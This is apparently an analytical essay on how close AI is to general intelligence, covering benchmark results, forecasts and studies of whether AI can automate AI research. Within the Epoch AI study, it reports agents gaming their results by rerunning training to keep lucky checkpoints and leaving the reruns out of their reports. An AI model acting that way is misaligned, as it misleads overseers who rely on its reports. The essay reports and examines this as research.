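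| Personalisation | Narrowed | Chatbots remember past conversations, but Forrester says they don't adapt to a user's preferences over months |
| Planning and conceptual leaps | Narrowed | Corrêa and colleagues found that models rival planning programs on puzzles; Ord found very little evidence of new concepts |
| Transparency and consistency | Open | Marcus notes that outsiders know little about how Astra works and that it appears harder to monitor than earlier systems |
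| Freedom from cognitive biases | Narrowed | Hagendorff and colleagues' results, which are three years old |
| Stable answers when the wording changes | Narrowed | The best models in Kelly and colleagues' exam fell from about 97% on single tries to 86% when every variant had to be right |

None of the eight gaps has closed, although counting primes and working with a whole book at once are no longer difficult for chatbots. The gaps remain partly because the headings are so broad. "Planning" covers everything from a four-line poem to a five-year building project, so that gap could keep narrowing for decades without closing.

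### Ten tasks and a deadline

It is easier to judge whether AI can do a particular task than whether it has a general ability. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out a bet between Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Taken at face value, those odds suit Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20/22, or about 91%. An early forecast by 54 people on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance of winning at 17%.

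The two men will agree on a panel of judges, who will decide whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. The list leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Marcus wrote on 3 September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This standard is stricter than the bet's, which does not allow the judges to count a task as failed just because nobody has tried it.

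The best evidence on two of the tasks came in November, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), the proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

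One of the tasks is to make a "paradigm-shifting" discovery "with little or no human involvement". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that AI could not have found it without months of guidance from Alpöge. He adds that nobody has yet drawn general lessons about mathematics from the proof's 250,000 pages. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution may come closer to meeting the condition on human involvement, but it would also have to count as paradigm-shifting.

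Another task is to convert published proofs into a form a computer can check. Marcus and Brundage softened the original wording after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. An AI would now have to convert 20 out of 20 papers, all resting on results already in formal libraries. A model that can write millions of lines of Lean can probably do this, although a model working on its own proof can choose steps that are easy to formalise.

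| Task | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Narrowed | Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 two points out of ten for working memory, which includes questions about a film, and GPT-5 four |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably closed | Several novels fit in a context window; forecasters on Metaculus gave 99% for a similar task before 2030 |
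| Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Narrowed | Web search helps, but some leading models still often invent answers |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Narrowed | OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, which doesn't require fast reactions |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Narrowed | Software can look up every citation, but courts have repeatedly caught lawyers citing invented cases |
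| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Narrowed | Agents have written a C compiler and a web browser, with faults |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book | Open | No known example |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | Open | No known example |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery | Narrowed | The Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs |
| Convert published proofs into checkable form | Probably closed | The Riemann proof in Lean |

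Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. Even if AI does everything else on the list, it must also succeed at at least one of the book, the screenplay and the discovery, and one reader of the bet commented that success at any of those would verge on superintelligence. If the judges met today, Brundage would probably lose, but that result would be a poor measure of what chatbots lack compared with ordinary adults, who can do only four of the ten tasks.

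### ARC-AGI-2 from 3% to 95.8%

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, is a harder version of the original ARC puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The average test-taker scored about 60%. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025.

By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize. The start-up Poetiq's system, built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% at about $30 a puzzle. For 2026, ARC Prize lists 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June, 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July, 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in September and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

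Small systems improved too. ARC Prize runs a contest in which programs must work offline on limited hardware, and Faisal reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Frieder scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard with a freely available model, compressed to run on four graphics cards for 12 hours. Several agents in that system write and test programs that transform the grids, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training and found no single decisive component, so for this test, at least, developers didn't have to discover one missing part.

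According to The Decoder, Chollet, who designed the puzzles, credits the progress to "test-time adaptation", in which a system modifies itself to suit the problem in front of it, rather than to larger models. He says large models without it, such as GPT-4.5, lagged far behind. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the refinement loop the main advance of 2025. In this loop, a system repeatedly improves a candidate solution to one puzzle, using feedback on each attempt.

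Chollet has drawn modest conclusions each time AI systems have beaten a version of ARC-AGI. In January 2025 he wrote that passing the first version showed only that a system had some fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and gave little indication of how much. A Fast Company article, quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, includes a harsher account of ARC-AGI-2, in which companies practised "preemptive brute forcing" by trying to guess every possible puzzle in advance. If a developer trains a model on millions of invented puzzles, a secret test puzzle may closely resemble one of them. In the same article, Chollet predicted that ARC-AGI-3 would be beaten the same way, but that beating it would be harder and more expensive.

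Chollet also claimed on Patel's podcast in June 2024, before the first reasoning models, that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He argued that OpenAI had led companies to stop publishing their best research, and that language models had drawn attention and talent away from other ideas. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quoted the remark again in October.

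Nobody can rerun those years without ChatGPT to find out. The models with the highest scores on his own tests are all built on language models, which counts somewhat against him. He could answer that they succeeded because developers added the adaptation he had been asking for. Marcus makes a similar point about Astra, which writes down explicit symbolic descriptions of the games it plays. He calls this "extraordinarily vindicating" because he had campaigned for such methods for nearly a decade. Both men may be right about what was missing, but developers added it to language models, which makes it harder to argue that language models were a detour.

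### Optimists' mistakes

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Networks did become good at finding particular diseases in particular kinds of scan. But Hinton had treated skill at reading scans as if it were the whole job. Radiologists also compare scans with patients' histories, deal with rare conditions, and advise other doctors, and hospitals kept hiring them. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

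AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September and counted four as misses, including this one. The other three were predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The one correct forecast was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Because the site tracks the most publicized predictions, its 20% success rate is weak evidence about optimists in general.

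Sceptics have made large errors as well. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Todd recalls that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. The AI researcher Aidan McLaughlin was too optimistic about the same milestone. He gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would reach it in 2025, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false. An OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem about nine months after the end of 2025.

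Sceptics and cautious forecasters have tended to underestimate how soon a model would pass a test or solve a well-defined problem, while optimists have tended to underestimate how much of a job no test covers.

### Did critics move the bar?

People who accuse critics of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it can point to a long series of tests that seemed to require real understanding until a machine passed them, including the Winograd schema challenge, PlanBench and the first two versions of ARC-AGI. The forum user who quoted the Fast Company article predicted that this pattern would continue, with high scores on ARC-AGI-3, excitement from believers, scorn from cynics, and then ARC-AGI-4.

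The other reading is that each test imperfectly measured an ability that is still missing. The Decoder takes roughly this view of ARC, saying that relentless optimisation of specialised systems undermined it as a test of learning efficiency.

The dates of a critic's statements can show whether the critic moved the bar. Chollet called the first ARC test very basic a few weeks after a preview version of o3 had scored 75.7% on it, so it is fair to suspect him of moving the bar. The same suspicion is unfair to ARC Prize over ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It did wrongly expect, as it admits, that AI would still need many more actions than people even when it could finish the games. Some critics admit defeat. Litt bet in March 2025 that AI would not write mathematics papers good enough for a prestigious journal, and Be Giant's *Why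 this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026.

But a critic who replaces a passed test with a harder one can still be right that the ability is missing. The best evidence that the tests were only stand-ins for the ability is that success on one often doesn't carry over to the next. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, though part of that gap came from a scaffold that discarded its reasoning. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6% on the same two tests. If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to cope with the unfamiliar, these models should have done much better on ARC-AGI-3.

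The stand-in reading can also become impossible to disprove. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* claims that language models have made no progress on planning, reliability or four other problems. The results on planning puzzles and long tasks contradict this. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra had no trouble with "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do". He is probably right, but anyone who can search every possible task after a model comes out will nearly always find one it fails.

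The best way to tell the two readings apart would be to give an old model a new test. Suppose ARC Prize releases a fourth version of its test and runs GPT-6.2 Astra on it without any further training. If Astra does about as well as people, it must have gained something more general than skill at the earlier puzzles. If it scores close to zero, and its successors reach 95% a year later after training on similar material, that would favour the stand-in reading.

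To test fairly whether models lack an ability, designers would have to choose the tasks without looking at how current models do on them. Test-makers often throw out whatever models can already solve, as happened with HumanSightBench, so models score low at first however capable they are. The designers should also test people under the same conditions and give the model its usual memory tools, so that a poor scaffold isn't mistaken for a missing ability. Critics would have to say beforehand what score would change their minds.

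## Could AI do the research that supplies the missing parts?

Most of the forecasts described so far assume that people will work out how to add each missing ability. In November 2026, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier because they thought AI might soon do this research itself. A model without lasting memory, for example, could still lead to AGI if it were good enough at AI research to design a successor that had it. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, because each model helps to build a better one.

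### Dwarkesh Patel's argument

In 2025 Patel had argued that chatbots could not replace most workers until they learned on the job. On 13 November 2026, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He set out the reasons in that essay and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published 11 days later. They amount to five steps:

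1. AI has become extremely good at well-defined mathematics problems, although, as Ord pointed out, there is little sign that it can ask powerful questions.
2. AI research consists largely of similar problems. A company wants a method that trains a better model, and it can try a method to see whether it works. It has little use for theory for its own sake, which is what mathematicians value most.
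3. AI will therefore soon do AI research as well as the best people.
4. A better way of building AI tends to improve many abilities at once. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to work for general text and for images too.
5. Automated research will squeeze as much progress as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year, and the models that result will be general in the way people are.

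Patel says that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor" and that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But the argument only requires AI to excel at one job, improving AI.

His example of a discovery AI might have made is the transformer. Before 2017, many researchers already knew that attention helped a network use information from far back in a text. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. That would have meant combining known ideas and patiently testing the combinations, which models now do well in mathematics.

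Patel also cites figures from the companies. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most went from about $1,000 worth of agent use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures show that researchers now hand over far more work to AI, but they don't measure how much faster researchers make discoveries.

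### How fast is research at Anthropic?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure that. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

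The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

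METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

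Outsiders cannot check the most important parts of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that public models alone would also fit a single jump with an otherwise unchanged pace. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

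If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why. Models improve through larger training runs and through better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only the methods sped up, the methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Better methods in turn take both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal importance,

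speed of improvement in methods = √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

with each quantity measured relative to its old level. With no extra computing power, tripling the speed takes nine times as much work. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra arrives at a speed-up of perhaps ten times. She calls this very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

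Both numbers call for some caution. In early 2025, METR timed experienced programmers who believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. The tools are much better now, but people may still misjudge their own speed. A tenfold speed-up also doesn't follow from Claude leading 26% of the work. If Claude did that share instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). For a tenfold speed-up, Claude would have to be helping a great deal with the other 74% as well, or leading much more of the work by October than in August.

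### Can an agent carry out a whole project?

METR's assessment was about people working with AI. Two other studies tested whether agents could do research on their own, and the results of both were much less impressive.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method. The goal was to match SDPO, a method recently published by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

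Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for that. Even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The agents' reports made their results look better than they were. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), while Sol left its reruns out of its report. A person would therefore have to check everything such an agent produced, which would use up some of the time it saved.

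Newer models did better, but they probably knew about SDPO from their training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without naming it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. So the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

The test was small because it had only one target. It was also hard, because SDPO was an idea that had worked, and nobody counted the failed ideas of all the people looking for something similar. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so the model's result may understate what Anthropic's own staff can get from their models.

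Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked members of the teams that wrote the papers to grade the results. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and extra money for experiments. The aim was a paper good enough for NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences.

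The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One grader called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". But the engineering went well. The agents repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions had expected them to get stuck on errors.

The agents went wrong in choosing what to do. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them all within 14 hours and spent the remaining days arguing that no solution of this kind existed. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of their running-cost budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced most of the same failures,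 but Sol spent all its money in just over two days.

The study has limits. It covers only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the AI reviewers, which had no record of such doubts, never recommended acceptance in the agents' own rounds of review either. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent also chose the questions for its own five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but found little novelty in them.

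This is consistent with METR's estimate, because an agent that does all the engineering but picks poor experiments can still greatly speed up a researcher who picks good ones. But it counts against step 3 of Patel's argument, at least for the models of mid-2026. How much it counts depends on step 2, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at the leading companies comes from open-ended research and how much from steadily improving a predefined score.

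### New dates from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, reacted to METR's assessment within days. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have, roughly 80% of the acceleration in METR's assessment. As late as August, their previous update had said their forecast dates had hardly changed.

They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it a 50% chance before 2029. By November all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

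| What they extended or modelled | When it gives a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| How much of Anthropic's research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| The extra speed-up from each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, using only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

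The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic and several start from METR's estimate. If the real acceleration were 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, several of the dates would move later together. The earliest date has a further problem, because the 1.7 was very unlikely under the full model and the forecasters are relying on the few runs that produced it. In a typical run of this kind, AI was as good as a median researcher at choosing experiments by September 2026. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested that summer were nowhere near this level, although Anthropic's unreleased models may be near it.

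The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a report from late November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. A two-week wait would barely change the forecast dates, but they would no longer apply if there were a long pause.

### Ege Erdil's doubts

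Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks there is around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he says he mainly disagrees with Kokotajlo about a "software-only singularity". In that scenario, the supply of chips stays fixed and the amount of real-world data stays roughly fixed. Better AI would have to use the same resources so much more efficiently that it produces still better AI, and this cycle would have to continue through many factors of ten before it fades. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to consider this likely.

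He does not expect progress to stall. By the end of 2027 he expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo puts the chance of the explosion above 50%. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data will disappear fairly quickly afterwards. METR's assessment cannot settle this disagreement, because a doubling of speed over one year, while Anthropic's computing power was also growing, is weak evidence of how far the cycle would run on a fixed supply of chips.

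### Can a program measure what is missing?

Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel replied to, objected that improving a score is the easy part. Someone must first turn a vague ability into a score that a model cannot cheat, and Wu thinks this is most of the work of making AGI.

Patel answers that good scores already exist. During pretraining, developers measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen. They could also measure how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Prediction error is a poor guide to the missing abilities, because a model can reduce it greatly without gaining any of them. The video games are a better measure because they test quick learning directly.

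EBR-bench, the board-game test on which models struggled in July, somewhat supports this. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Learning from practice was one of the clearest gaps on the old lists, and a game with a score was enough to show it narrowing. The result does not show whether the same models would get better at video editing with practice.

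Scores in AI research are also easier to cheat than proofs. A proof checker rejects a false proof however many times an agent tries, but a training run gives a slightly different score each time. An agent can therefore get a better number by repeating a useless experiment, as Sol and Fable 5 did. Careful testing on fresh data would catch this, but each extra test takes more computing time. The comparison with mathematics in step 2 is therefore only partly right.

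Another model might be able to score work that no program can. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study found many of the faults that the human graders later found, so developers might train agents to satisfy such reviewers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have appeared just as accurate. The reviewers also listed the fatal faults among many trivial ones. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's tests of judgement that November.

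### Would experiments run short of computing power?

Cotra's formula assumes that researchers' work can substitute for experiments fairly easily, which nobody has established. Under the formula, extra researchers always help, and a hundred times as much work with the same chips would make methods improve ten times as fast.

If the speed is instead the harmonic mean of the two, a hundred times as much work would almost double it, and no amount of work could more than double it. An automated research team would spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish. METR's central estimate counts against a limit this strict, since by Cotra's reasoning it implies that methods are improving two to three times as fast. The lower end of METR's range would fit either formula. METR examined possible bottlenecks, but Mowshowitz says that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

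The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study stopped with money left, and the graders objected to their choice of experiments, so computing power was not their main problem. Better judgement would get more out of the same chips, which is why Lifland and colleagues pay so much attention to it. But computing power would still limit research, because the value of some methods may be visible only in very large training runs.

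John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described a more ordinary bottleneck in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. He said that a model may write far more code than a person, but this does not make a researcher 100 times as productive, because the tasks the model does badly still limit the researcher's output. Each new model removes some of these weak points, and people discover others after using it for about a month.

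### Practice that a laboratory cannot provide

Even perfect AI researchers might not be able to supply every missing ability from inside a data centre. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that most work gives it nothing to practise on. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the product, and the internet is full of programs. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," Reed writes, meaning that no public archive records how founders persuade investors to fund a growing company.

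Reed rejects the usual answer that a better learner would need less data, because the relevant data may not exist at all. Simulations could not supply the missing data, because customers and rivals reveal what they want only when somebody makes them a real offer. Reed compares this with planning for weeks to win a complicated board game and finding the plan useless within five minutes of meeting the other players.

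The best reply is that a laboratory could develop a model that learns as quickly as a good new employee, then let it learn each job by doing it, rather than teach it every job itself. Patel's video editors learned that way, from far less material than any model now needs. Reed anticipates this reply too, and doubts that researchers could tell which of two learning methods was better without testing them on a varied set of real problems.

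Reed seems right about jobs with slow feedback. Unfamiliar games can show that one method learns faster than another, but models that did well on one set of puzzles have often done badly on the next, so the method that does best on games might still fail at office work. An AI also can't quickly find out whether a year-long project succeeded, however fast it thinks.

But AI companies are less isolated from the world than his argument requires. They employ accountants, lawyers and video editors, and they sell agents to other businesses, some of which might agree to share records of the work. Cursor's developers already retrain their model several times a day on what programmers accept or reject. A company that had automated its research could test a new learning method on its own staff's work within weeks. It would learn faster about tasks that take a day or so than about those that take months.
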